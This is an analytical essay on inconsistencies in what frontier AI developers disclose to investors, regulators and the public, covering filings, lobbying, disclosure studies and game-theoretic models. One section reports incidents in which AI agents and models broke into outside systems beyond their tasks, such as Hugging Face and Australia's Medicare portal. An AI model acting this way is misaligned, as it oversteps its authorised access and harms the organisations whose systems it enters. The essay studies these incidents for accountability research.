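SpaceX was blunter than Anthropic about harm that had already occurred. In its amended S-1, filed on 3 June 2026, it told investors that regulators and police in several countries were investigating allegations that people had used its AI products to create sexual images of others without consent and sexualised content depicting children. It also disclosed proposed class actions over the same allegations, an Irish inquiry into how its Grok model had used personal data, and that it had previously lost access to some markets because of sanctions. It warned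 that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes increased the risk of lawsuits and investigations. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, called the disclosures about Grok "unvarnished".

SpaceX had little to gain from being vague about the investigations and lawsuits, which were already public. It wrote only briefly about more speculative dangers, including "AI deception" in a long list with sycophancy, defamation and export controls, and warning that governments might restrict AI if people came to see it as disruptive to society. The passages on Grok would seem surprisingly mundane to someone who had heard Musk publicly put the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10% or 20% in 2024.

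One of SpaceX's sentences closely resembles one in Meta's annual report for 2024. Meta wrote that it "cannot guarantee that third parties will not use" its AI for improper purposes, including harmful content, cyberattacks and privacy violations. SpaceX used nearly the same list but wrote that third parties "have in the past used, and may in the future use" its AI this way, thereby admitting that misuse had already happened. Meta had less excuse for treating misuse as hypothetical, because it has given away powerful models for years and people have certainly misused some of them.

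Meta's safety framework of February 2025 covered much graver harms, namely catastrophic cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta wrote that it would stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk. Alphabet's documents differ in a similar way. In its annual report for 2024, Alphabet warned that its AI tools might have unintended effects on human rights, privacy and employment, which could lead to lawsuits and damage its reputation. By September 2025, the safety framework of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, also covered models that might interfere with people's ability to redirect them or shut them down.

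Meta and Alphabet can justify giving most AI product risks less space in their filings than Anthropic would, because AI is only part of their business. A lawsuit that could ruin a small developer might cost Alphabet a few days' profit. This reasoning does not apply to catastrophic risks, because a disaster that threatens everyone is just as serious whatever else the responsible company does.

The listed Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, told investors about existing legal problems with obvious financial consequences. Zhipu's prospectus covered its place on the US Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology, and MiniMax's covered a copyright suit by Disney and other film studios. Zhipu had made a different kind of statement to governments at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, where it joined Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and others in promising to define the point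 at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable.

### What legislators hear

Developers tend to stress danger at hearings and cost once there is a bill. OpenAI's record is the longest and has the most turns.

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency license AI models above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. He also called for safety standards and independent audits. He was less direct about what he feared. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an old blog post in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have meant the threat to jobs. Altman responded by talking about jobs. Another witness, Gary Marcus, then pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman replied that the industry could "cause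 significant harm to the world".

Two weeks later, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a public statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman had told the senators nothing false, but his answer to them was milder than the statement.

OpenAI had given European officials a different message. In TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) described a paper that the company sent them in September 2022, which TIME obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The EU was considering whether to classify general-purpose AI systems as "high-risk", which would bring heavy legal duties. OpenAI argued against this, writing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", but acknowledging that people could put it to high-risk uses.

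The paper and the testimony conflict less than TIME's headline suggests. GPT-3, from 2020, was much weaker than the models Altman wanted governments to license, and he had told the senators that the rules should not burden less capable systems. It is more troubling that Altman asked for regulation on television while OpenAI sent its objections to an actual draft law to officials, and that the public saw those objections nine months later because a journalist asked for them.

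In 2024, California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, arguing that frontier AI needed federal rules rather than "a patchwork of state laws". Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any of the bill's provisions. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was proposed.

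A sincere preference for federal over state law could explain OpenAI's opposition to a state law, but not the changes in its position on federal law. That position softened in 2025. In March, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in exchange for a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government. In May, the Washington Post reported, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous", though such approval is hard to distinguish from the licensing he had proposed two years earlier. On 9 September 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules.

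Anthropic was closer to supporting SB 1047, though more hesitant than its public warnings might suggest. In a July 2024 letter, it asked legislators to remove the state's power to act before harm occurred and to drop plans for a new regulator. After they weakened the bill, Amodei wrote to California's governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain. The governor vetoed the bill, and about a month later Anthropic told the public that governments should act urgently within 18 months.

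Anthropic's later positions match its public warnings better. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* recounts that Amodei wrote in the New York Times against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI had instead asked the governor to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had made certain federal or European commitments.

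Google and Meta both opposed SB 1047. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had written in 2023 that AI was too important not to regulate, "and too important not to regulate well". With that second clause, his statement is consistent with opposing almost any particular bill. In 2025 Google and OpenAI both asked the White House for a federal law that would override state rules on frontier models.

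Meta's letter on SB 1047 argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and alter, by holding them responsible for what other people did with the models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a compatible case to the public in July 2024, writing that open models would be safer than closed ones. A year later he conceded part of the worry behind the bill, writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

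### When models reached outside systems

In 2026 several developers had to explain that their models had got into other people's computer systems. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* describes a string of such cases since July. The dates below for Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, come mainly from OpenAI's August incident report, and those for Anthropic's evaluations from Anadolu Agency.

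| Developer and event | Company knew | Affected party or government told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face had found the break-in itself by 16 July | 16 July (the break-in), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
| Anthropic: models breach three organisations in evaluations dating back to April | Not established | Not established | 30 July |
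| OpenAI: model reaches Australia's Medicare portal | August | 10 September | By 29 September |
| Google: event in May | Not established | Not established | September, when Google confirmed it |

OpenAI told the public about its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after concluding that its agents were probably responsible. It reached that conclusion a week after the attack ended, and for the last four days of that week the public knew that someone had broken in but not who. A disclosure deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would not shorten that week, and it might even reward a company for monitoring its models badly.

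By contrast, OpenAI learned of the Medicare case in August and told the Australian government 10 to 40 days later, depending on the exact day it learned. The company may have needed some of that time to work out what its model had done. But Hugging Face had already announced its own break-in before OpenAI came forward, which gave OpenAI less reason to wait in that case. Two cases are too few to show that this explains the difference in timing.

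Anthropic disclosed its three breaches together, about three months or more after the earliest of the evaluations. Google confirmed its event at least three months after it happened. Whether either company was slow depends on when it discovered the problem. Outsiders usually have to rely on the company for that date, and the company has an obvious interest in giving a late one.

Google's case also shows that disclosing only what matters to shareholders may do little to help the people affected. Alphabet published quarterly results in July, after the incident but before it was confirmed. Even if Google already knew, it might reasonably have decided that one incident was too small to matter to investors in a company of Alphabet's size. The owner of the affected system would have wanted to know about the incident whether or not it affected Alphabet's earnings.

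OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, the day before it told Australia about the Medicare portal incident. The incident does not contradict the call and arguably strengthens the case for such rules. But American legislators who considered the proposal that day, and the Australian government, lacked a relevant piece of evidence that OpenAI had held since August.

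## Studies that measure gaps in disclosure

Journalists, critics or the developers themselves had already drawn attention to most of the cases in the last two sections. Those cases show that frontier developers' statements sometimes diverge, but not how often. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to choose statements by a fixed rule and count the conflicts, and nobody appears to have published such a study.

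Four recent studies have examined how many companies mention AI risks in public and in how much detail, which is related to whether their claims are consistent. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10-Ks, the annual reports that US listed companies file with the SEC. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) did a similar analysis for Britain. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covered fewer companies but more kinds of document. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared filings with harm that AI had already done.

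Most of the companies in these studies do not develop frontier models. The studies also measure silence or vagueness rather than inconsistency, and a company that never mentions a risk to anyone is still consistent.

| Study | Material | Who coded it | Check on the coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | Over 30,000 US annual reports for 2020–2024 | A keyword search, then two researchers for 444 sentences from 50 companies | The two agreed on 82% to 95.5% of labels, depending on the category |
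| Jaworski and Sutton | 9,821 UK annual reports from 2020 to early 2026 | A language model | One person labelled 474 passages |
| Saeri and colleagues | 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest companies | A language model, with human review of every company's results | People independently coded 500 passages |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 18,229 US filings and 9,001 AI incidents | A language model | One person labelled 100 incidents and 100 passages |

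### Silence and vagueness

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the share of US companies that mention AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. They also read the AI passages of the ten largest technology companies and two random groups of 20 others. Legal and competitive risks took up the most space, and no company mentioned dangerous AI capabilities or job losses caused by AI. The large technology companies tended to attribute harm to outsiders who misused their models. The researchers thought much of the wording was boilerplate, but they had no systematic way to measure that.

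Jaworski and Sutton had a language model rate passages about AI risk in company reports as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. Boilerplate passages could appear in any company's report, moderate ones name a specific area of risk, and substantive ones explain how the harm would come about and give concrete controls, named systems or targets. In 2025, 41.2% of UK reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% were rated substantive.

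That second figure probably understates how many reports contain some useful detail. Each report received the most common rating among its passages, so a report with one substantive passage and two moderate ones counted as moderate. The check on the model was also weaker than it looks, because the researchers re-examined the human labels wherever the model disagreed.

Only four of the 9,821 reports described harm that AI had caused. Jaworski and Sutton take this as a sign that companies report incidents elsewhere, not that incidents are rare.

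Saeri and colleagues found that 32% of the world's 100 largest companies publicly acknowledged none of the 24 AI risks the study looked for. They estimate that the same is true of 62% of the largest 1,000. They found no correlation between companies' acknowledgement of a risk and its severity as rated by 272 experts. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only two acknowledged that of misalignment.

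This is weak evidence about frontier developers. The sample contains only companies that were publicly listed in December 2025, so OpenAI and Anthropic are missing. It also leaves out system cards, where a developer is most likely to discuss misalignment. The other 11 developers may have described misalignment at length in documents the researchers did not count.

Saeri and colleagues also pooled each company's documents. A company that warned shareholders about a risk but left it off its website scored the same as one that disclosed it in both places. Pooling is a reasonable way to find out whether a company acknowledges a risk anywhere, but it hides the differences that a study of consistency would look for. The researchers have published their data, so someone could probably sort the passages by audience without collecting the documents again.

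### Warnings compared with events

Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had disclosed the type of risk involved in each of 1,901 incidents, using the same list of 24 risks as Saeri and colleagues. In 950 incidents (50%), the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet's annual filings before and after these events warned of the first type of harm but not the second.

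Disclosure rates depended heavily on who was harmed. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of incidents in which an AI system failed, made errors or came under attack, but for only 2% of incidents that harmed society at large, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. Allmendinger and colleagues explain that a failing product threatens the company's income, whereas harm spread across the public rarely gives any one person a legal claim against the company. They observed disclosures but not costs, so they cannot rule out that some companies hid real financial risks.

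The overall share of incidents with no matching company disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but it hardly fell for incidents involving harm to society.

Of the four studies, this one comes closest to testing for half-truths, because it checks whether companies updated their warnings after an incident. Companies had warned of the relevant risk both before and after 845 incidents. In 23 of these cases they revised the warning to name the product, technology or harm involved, and in 10 they reported the incident itself. In the rest, the warning either stayed the same or changed without referring to the incident.

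Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to warnings only by type of risk, and they caution that omitting a warning is not necessarily illegal, so their results are not a count of misleading filings. They also had to leave out OpenAI because it files no annual report with the SEC, although it had more recorded incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet.

### Two versions of one S-1

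The National Law Review (2026) compared what Anthropic told the SEC with what it told investors, using the company's first confidential draft, which only SEC staff could read in June, and the S-1 that investors received on 26 October. Outsiders can make this comparison because a company must publish its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors.

The most unusual item was a table of payments to which Anthropic had committed itself. In the first draft the company divided these into property leases, equipment leases and purchases it could not cancel. By October it had switched to the accounting categories of operating and finance leases, kept purchase commitments as a third group and written much longer footnotes. But the table contained no amounts in the first draft, in any of the five confidential amendments or in the public S-1. Anthropic filled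 it in on 2 November, and the total was $895.4 billion. (The National Law Review gives the purchase commitments within that total as both $313.8 billion and $320 billion, and does not explain the difference.)

Anthropic also left its third-quarter revenue blank in October and supplied it in the November amendment. The amendment still omitted the share price and the number of shares on offer, as is normal at that stage, and it also omitted "run-rate revenue" at 31 October. Anthropic calculates this figure by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and monthly subscription fees by 12. Its accounts ended on 30 September, so investors would have to compare two revenue figures that covered different periods and were calculated differently.

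The National Law Review looks for revisions that resemble those companies commonly make after comments from SEC staff, but acknowledges that some changes reflect new events or management's own choices. For example, Anthropic needed third-quarter results whether or not SEC staff asked for them, because its June accounts would have become too old to use on 13 November, six days before its shares began trading. Better evidence of what the SEC prompted should follow, because the SEC normally publishes its staff's comments and the company's replies, though no sooner than 20 business days after a review ends.

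The comparison focuses on financial items. Applying the same method to the risk factors could show whether Anthropic had already warned in June about models getting into other organisations' systems, or added the warning after it disclosed its own breaches in July.

### What drug companies said about refusals

The closest full test comes from the pharmaceutical industry. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. The FDA used to keep these letters secret, so the public generally knew only what the company chose to put in a press release, according to The BMJ's *The many problems of the research enterprise* (2015).

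Peter Lurie and colleagues worked at the FDA, so they could read both the agency's letters to applicants and the applicants' press releases. Their 2015 BMJ study covered 61 letters sent between August 2008 and June 2013 (Karst and Torrente, *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, 2015). They split each letter into separate statements, one for each problem with the application, and looked for the same problem in the press release (RAPS, *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency*). They used a lenient standard, counting a match if the press release covered the same issue, even in much less detail (Pink Sheet, 2015).

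| Content of the FDA's letters | Matched in a press release |
|---|---|
| All statements of a deficiency | 93 of 687 (14%) |
| Safety deficiencies | 22 of 150 (15%) |
| Efficacy deficiencies | 30 of 191 (16%) |
| Letters that called for a new safety or efficacy trial | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| Letters that reported more deaths among treated patients | 1 of 7 |

Companies issued no press release for 11 of the FDA rejection letters, and for another 13, the press release matched nothing in the letter. Adding the companies' SEC filings raised the number of matches only from 93 to 101, according to *Reasons for FDA Drug Rejections Hidden from Investors and Public*, a law firm's summary of coverage in Forbes.

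These numbers measure how much the companies left out, not how much of what they said was false. A press release that accurately gave only one of the FDA's 11 reasons would score 1 in 11. The 13 releases that matched nothing could have been untrue or too vague to match, and the published counts do not separate the two.

The Rheumatologist reported that companies listed on a stock exchange were more likely to issue a press release, and that their releases matched more of the FDA's points. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), a later study by FDA staff, found a larger gap. It examined 103 letters in which the agency refused to review applications because they were too incomplete. Companies listed in the United States disclosed 14 of their 42 letters, while private companies disclosed 1 of 35, and the company that disclosed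 it was preparing to list.

This is consistent with securities law prompting companies to disclose more, although listed and private companies may differ in other ways too. Small companies also disclosed more often than large ones, giving at least one of the FDA's reasons for 10 of their 51 letters, compared with 1 of 51 for large companies, perhaps because a single refusal matters less to a large company's shareholders.

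In 2015 Lurie thought publishing the letters would probably require changing the FDA's regulations, according to The Rheumatologist. But in July 2025 the agency released more than 200 letters about products it had since approved, and cited the BMJ study as a reason. That September it released another 89 and promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them. Anyone can now compare companies' press releases with the reasons the FDA gave in these letters.

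No regulator writes an equivalent letter about a frontier model before its release, so a study of AI developers would mostly have to compare their own statements with each other.

### A protocol for frontier developers

To choose the statements, the researchers would decide before reading any of them which developers to include, both publicly traded and private, and fix a window around each major model release, such as 30 days before to 90 days after. They would then collect every public statement in that window about the model's abilities, hazards and incidents. Hand-picked collections, such as the one kept by the campaign group ControlAI, can supply examples but not an estimate of how often gaps occur. Starting soon would also let the researchers compare OpenAI before and after its planned stock market listing, which would test the effect of listing better than comparing different companies.

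Like Lurie's team, the researchers would break each document into single claims. They would pair two claims if the developer made them to different audiences about the same property of the same version of a model. If one document makes a claim that the other does not address, they would count it as an omission and report it separately.

Studies that compare a developer's claims to different audiences would also need pairs of claims made to the same audience, such as two passages from investor documents. If 4% of pairs contradict each other both within and between audiences, the developer is probably careless. A much higher rate between audiences would suggest that it tailors its claims.

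To blind the coding, an assistant would remove the names of the company, model and speaker, along with any sign of the audience, and shuffle the pairs of claims. Two coders would then judge each pair independently. Legal phrasing will sometimes reveal that a claim comes from an S-1, so the coders should also guess each claim's audience. If they guess right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed. A language model could do some of the coding, but not one made by a developer in the sample.

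**Separating contradiction from detail.** The coders would first judge the two claims alone. They would then judge them again after seeing the definitions, dates and test conditions in the source documents, along with any reconciliation statement (a published explanation of why two figures or descriptions of the same thing differ). The examples below use Tarnwell, the invented company whose model left its task in 14 of 1,000 test runs against a limit of 10.

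| What the coders find | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claims cannot both be true, even with the definitions and conditions | Contradiction | "Passed all our tests" and "14 runs against a limit of 10" |
| The conflict disappears once they see the definitions or conditions | Different meanings | "Only within authorised tasks", where one document means permissions and the other the user's request |
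| Both were true when made, but the facts changed in between | Change over time | "14 runs" in April and "3 runs" in August |
| Both are true, and the less detailed one leaves no false impression | Difference in detail | "Sometimes leaves its task" and "left its task in 1.4% of runs" |
| Both are true, but the less detailed one leaves a false impression | Possible half-truth | "May leave its task" and "left its task in 1.4% of runs" |

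The last two rows are the hardest to tell apart because the coders have to judge what an ordinary reader would infer. The researchers could test those pairs of claims by showing volunteers only the less detailed claim and asking what they believe. They would look for selective disclosure after unblinding the data, since it depends on who received the information and when.

Contradictions will probably be rare, so the percentage of pairs on which coders agree is a misleading measure of reliability. If two coders each flag three of 100 pairs of claims as contradictions, but not the same three, they agree on 94% of the pairs but on none of the contradictions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, would be slightly below zero in this example. A third coder would settle disputed pairs.

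The researchers would ask each developer to explain its apparent contradictions before publishing, though they could not count on answers. Saeri and colleagues reached 173 companies by email, and 16 replied. The researchers should report the number of contradictions per 100 pairs as the main result, along with the number of claims, so that readers do not mistake a developer that says little for a consistent one.

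Outsiders could apply this method only to public documents. A state regulator that receives confidential risk and incident reports could apply it to those too, as FDA staff did with the agency's letters.

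## Why the messages diverge

Investors pay more for a company whose models are powerful, but a regulator may restrict those models. A developer therefore has a reason to describe the same model differently to each. Game theory can show when a developer would act on that incentive, and when speaking to everyone at once removes it. Statements also diverge for ordinary reasons, such as cautious lawyers, and telling which reason applies requires evidence.

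### One speaker, two audiences

In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) model a sender who knows which of two situations is real and two receivers who do not. Each receiver chooses between two actions and wants her choice to fit the situation. The sender can say anything, because his talk is "cheap", meaning that it does not directly affect his payoff, commits him to nothing and cannot be checked. But the receivers understand his incentives, so they believe him only when he has no reason to lie.

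Suppose a developer knows whether its new model's capability is high or low. If investors believe it is high, the developer gains 10 if they are right but only 4 if they are wrong, because disappointed customers will soon leave. If a regulator believes it is high, the developer loses 6 from the resulting restrictions, whether or not the belief is true. The developer neither gains nor loses from an audience that believes capability is low.

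In private, the developer always tells investors "high", because 10 and 4 are both better than nothing. It always tells the regulator "low", to avoid losing 6. Both audiences can work this out, so they ignore the developer and learn nothing.

Now suppose the developer has to give both audiences the same public message. When capability is high, saying "high" gains 10 from investors and loses 6 from the regulator's response, for a net of 4, so the developer says it. When capability is low, saying "high" would gain only 4 and still lose 6, for a net of −2, so the developer does better to admit the truth and get 0. Both audiences can therefore believe the public message, even though the developer would have misled each of them in private.

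This happy result depends on the regulator's belief costing the right amount.

| Cost if the regulator believes "high" | Payoff from "high" when true | Payoff from "high" when false | Public message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | Always "high" |
| 6 | 4 | −2 | The truth |
| 12 | −2 | −8 | Always "low" |

A consistency rule therefore produces truth only when the cost lies between 4 and 10. If the regulator is too weak, the developer boasts to everyone, and if the regulator is too harsh, it plays dumb with everyone. In both cases its statements agree perfectly and tell nobody anything. (A penalty for lying to investors would reduce the 4, so a weaker regulator would be enough.)

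Farrell and Gibbons put this more generally. Let *v*₁ be what the sender gains with the first audience if it believes the truth rather than the opposite when capability is high, and *v*₂ the same when capability is low. Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the equivalents for the second audience. The sender can be honest with the first audience in private if neither *v*₁ nor *v*₂ is negative, and with the second if neither *w*₁ nor *w*₂ is. He can be honest in public if neither *v*₁ + *w*₁ nor *v*₂ + *w*₂ is negative. In the example, with a cost of 6, the *v*s are 10 and −4, the *w*s are −6 and 6, and the sums are 4 and 2. Five outcomes are possible:

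| Outcome | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Full communication | Honest with both audiences | Honest |
| One-sided discipline | Honest with one | Honest |
| Mutual discipline | Honest with neither | Honest |
| Subversion | Honest with one | Uninformative |
| No communication | Honest with neither | Uninformative |

The developer with a cost of 6 is a case of mutual discipline. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that wants a high credit rating from bond-raters and low wage demands from its union, and so is tempted to exaggerate its profits to the raters and understate them to the union.

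Supporters of a consistency rule should worry most about subversion, where a rule meant to prevent double talk stops a developer from giving the regulator an honest warning. Suppose a developer discovers that its model may help people make a weapon. If it tells the regulator, government experts will help with the fix, which is worth 3 to the developer, while raising a false alarm would lose it 2. It therefore tells the regulator the truth in private. But if investors hear the same message and their reaction loses the developer 8, admitting the hazard brings 3 − 8 = −5, so the developer keeps quiet.

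Something similar may happen when outside evaluators work inside a developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers may be more willing to let evaluators in if the findings stay private. But outsiders then cannot judge the review, and the developer faces no public pressure to address the findings.

In the 1989 model, a sender who would be honest with each audience separately is always honest in public too, because its gain from public honesty is the sum of its gains with each audience, and neither is negative. This result can fail when there are three types of sender instead of two. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found cases in which private talk can inform the receivers but no public statement is credible. *Going Public* (2026) models a project that depends on a collective decision and proves that the project's sponsor does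 at least as well with public messages as with private ones. With public messages, the sponsor can no longer tell different people different things, but it gains credibility.

The basic idea has some experimental support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play such games in a laboratory. Senders passed on more information in games where the theory allows honest communication, and adding a second audience changed what they told the first.

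A developer can also avoid choosing between its audiences by staying vague. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 50% chance that capability is high. Investors will invest at 50%, but the regulator will act only if it is at least 70% sure. A developer that reveals nothing then gets the investors' money without the restrictions, which is worth 10 if capability is high and 4 if it is low. An honest public message would be worth only 4 if capability is high and 0 if it is low. Farrell and Gibbons show that this can happen whenever two audiences, without further information, would act as if they believed opposite things. A rule that requires a developer's statements to agree, but does not require it to make any, still allows this.

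### When silence is bad news

According to a well-known argument in economics, vagueness should not benefit the speaker, because the audience will assume the worst. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may stay silent but may not lie. A seller with 100 apples will say so. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 will also speak up, and so on down. Only a seller with an empty box has no reason to speak, so buyers conclude that a silent seller's box is empty.

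Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold evidence about his product but cannot misreport it. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", treating anything withheld as very unfavourable, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything. The argument rests on several assumptions, most of which fail for AI risk. If they held, a ban on lying would make disclosure laws unnecessary.

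Buyers must be able to check what sellers tell them. Anyone can count apples, but Grossman points out that a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is too vague to verify. A claim that a model is "safe" is also too vague. Even a precise test score is hard to check, because customers may not be using the model that the developer tested. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documents and ordinary access were generally not enough to verify that customers were using the tested model.

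Buyers also have to be able to tell when a seller is withholding information, and Milgrom assumes they always can. But when a developer publishes no result for some hazard, outsiders usually cannot tell whether it got a bad result or never ran the test. Saeri and colleagues describe the related problem that outsiders cannot distinguish a company that manages its AI risks well but says nothing from one that does not manage them at all.

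It is also harder to hold a developer's silence against it when disclosure has drawbacks. Describing a dangerous capability may help criminals or invite lawsuits, and Saeri and colleagues think that companies that disclose AI risks get little credit and may attract criticism. A developer may therefore have respectable reasons for silence.

Even when all these conditions hold, people are not suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports an experiment with 324 people. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. In theory, everyone with a 2 or more should reveal it. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 did, but most of those with a 2 stayed silent. Silence was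 the better choice for them because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing.

Players behaved as theory predicted only when they switched roles and learned the true number after each of 45 rounds. People who judge AI developers don't get such feedback. They may never learn what a developer left out, and if there were a catastrophe, they would learn it only once, when it was too late. Jin and colleagues also list reasons from earlier research why real sellers stay silent, including that a seller may avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can demand to see it.

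A developer's audiences disagree about what counts as bad news, unlike Grossman's buyers, who all want more apples. If a developer says nothing about capability, investors should suspect that the model is weak and regulators that it is powerful. Even with a single audience, silence does not always mean bad news. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) cites a study in which the restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not display them, while those rated slightly lower displayed theirs to stand out.

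The unravelling argument also relies on buyers punishing silence by paying less. Many of the people an AI system could harm buy nothing from its developer, so they cannot punish its silence this way, however suspicious they are.

### Innocent reasons

A listed company's lawyers write risk factors to protect it from shareholders who might later complain that nobody warned them. They want to mention every danger while admitting as little as possible that other plaintiffs could use. This partly explains why Anthropic wrote "could" about behaviour its testers had already seen. Marketing staff, by contrast, are employed to promote the company's products. The two groups can therefore seem to be describing different companies, even if both are honest and neither has read what the other wrote.

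US securities rules also limit what a company may say while it is selling shares. Regulators can treat an enthusiastic interview as an illegal offer, so lawyers tend to keep executives quiet in the months around a listing. This is a good explanation for a cancelled interview. But the rules still allow companies to release ordinary factual information about the business, so they are a poor explanation for a test result missing from a system card.

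Some details are dangerous to publish. A developer that finds its model can break into a widely used program should tell the program's maker before it tells the public. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) warns that people who find such abilities may publicize them too early if they have no trusted way to report them, and so draw attackers' attention. Developers may also have a less innocent reason to keep quiet. The paper notes that they may avoid reporting to the government because they fear enforcement.

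Finally, a developer's staff may disagree about the risks. Nobody has a reliable method for estimating the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, so a safety researcher may put it above 10% while a colleague in finance thinks the idea is far-fetched. If one speaks on a podcast and the other to shareholders, the company's messages will differ even though both people are sincere.

### Concealment and distortion

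Companies in other industries have deliberately misled people about the dangers of their products. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to identify four ways companies can conceal risks. They can influence what research people do and how they do it, control who sees the results inside and outside the company, affect how much people trust the evidence, or avoid acknowledging a risk at all.

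*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, cites some of the worst cases of companies misrepresenting their products. For decades, tobacco companies promoted smoking as safe with the help of flawed research and scientists they had chosen to fund. Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars.

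An AI developer could do the same by skipping a test its model is likely to fail, showing a bad result only to its lawyers, hiring an evaluator likely to be lenient, or never recording that a model has crossed a threshold. These precedents show what companies have done when the truth would have hurt their business, but they are not evidence that any particular AI developer has done any of this.

### Telling them apart

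Each innocent explanation makes predictions that outsiders can sometimes check.

| Explanation | What we should also see | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers are limiting liability | Claims about success as carefully hedged as the warnings | Vague warnings beside confident boasts |
| Offering rules restrict speech | Silence that ends soon after the offering | Silence that covers only bad news, or continues for years |
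| Details would help attackers | Officials receive them in confidence | Officials do not receive them either |
| Staff disagree | Disagreement in internal records, whoever is listening | Each audience hears only the view that suits the company |
| Departments do not coordinate | Mistakes that hurt the company about as often as they help | Mistakes that nearly always help |

The last row is the easiest to test with public documents. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and compared the changes with each developer's own account of them. For 64% of the important changes, developers did not tell readers what had changed and in which direction, and for 30% they gave no hint at all. Zhu reasons that if the cause is specialisation, with announcements written by people who do not know about every edit, the omissions should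 be uneven but not favour one direction. But developers left out 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one.

This is some evidence of strategy, but not proof. The staff who write an announcement may notice a new promise more easily than a deleted clause. A model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, even though Anthropic is among the developers studied, and no human apart from Zhu coded the changes independently. The study concerns what developers tell the public about changes over time, so it does not show that they tailor claims to different audiences.

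Internal records are much better evidence because they show what people knew when they wrote something. If an early draft of a system card contains a bad result and someone asks by email for it to be removed before investors see it, most innocent explanations become hard to believe. Much of what researchers know about the tobacco industry's methods comes from such records. According to E&E News' *Paper tells how industries ‘shape the narrative’ on health threats*, an archive at the University of California, San Francisco, began with internal tobacco documents released through lawsuits and freedom of information requests, and now covers fossil fuels and chemicals too. But lawsuits are slow. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that litigation eventually brought the tobacco companies' information to light, but only with devastating consequences for public health.

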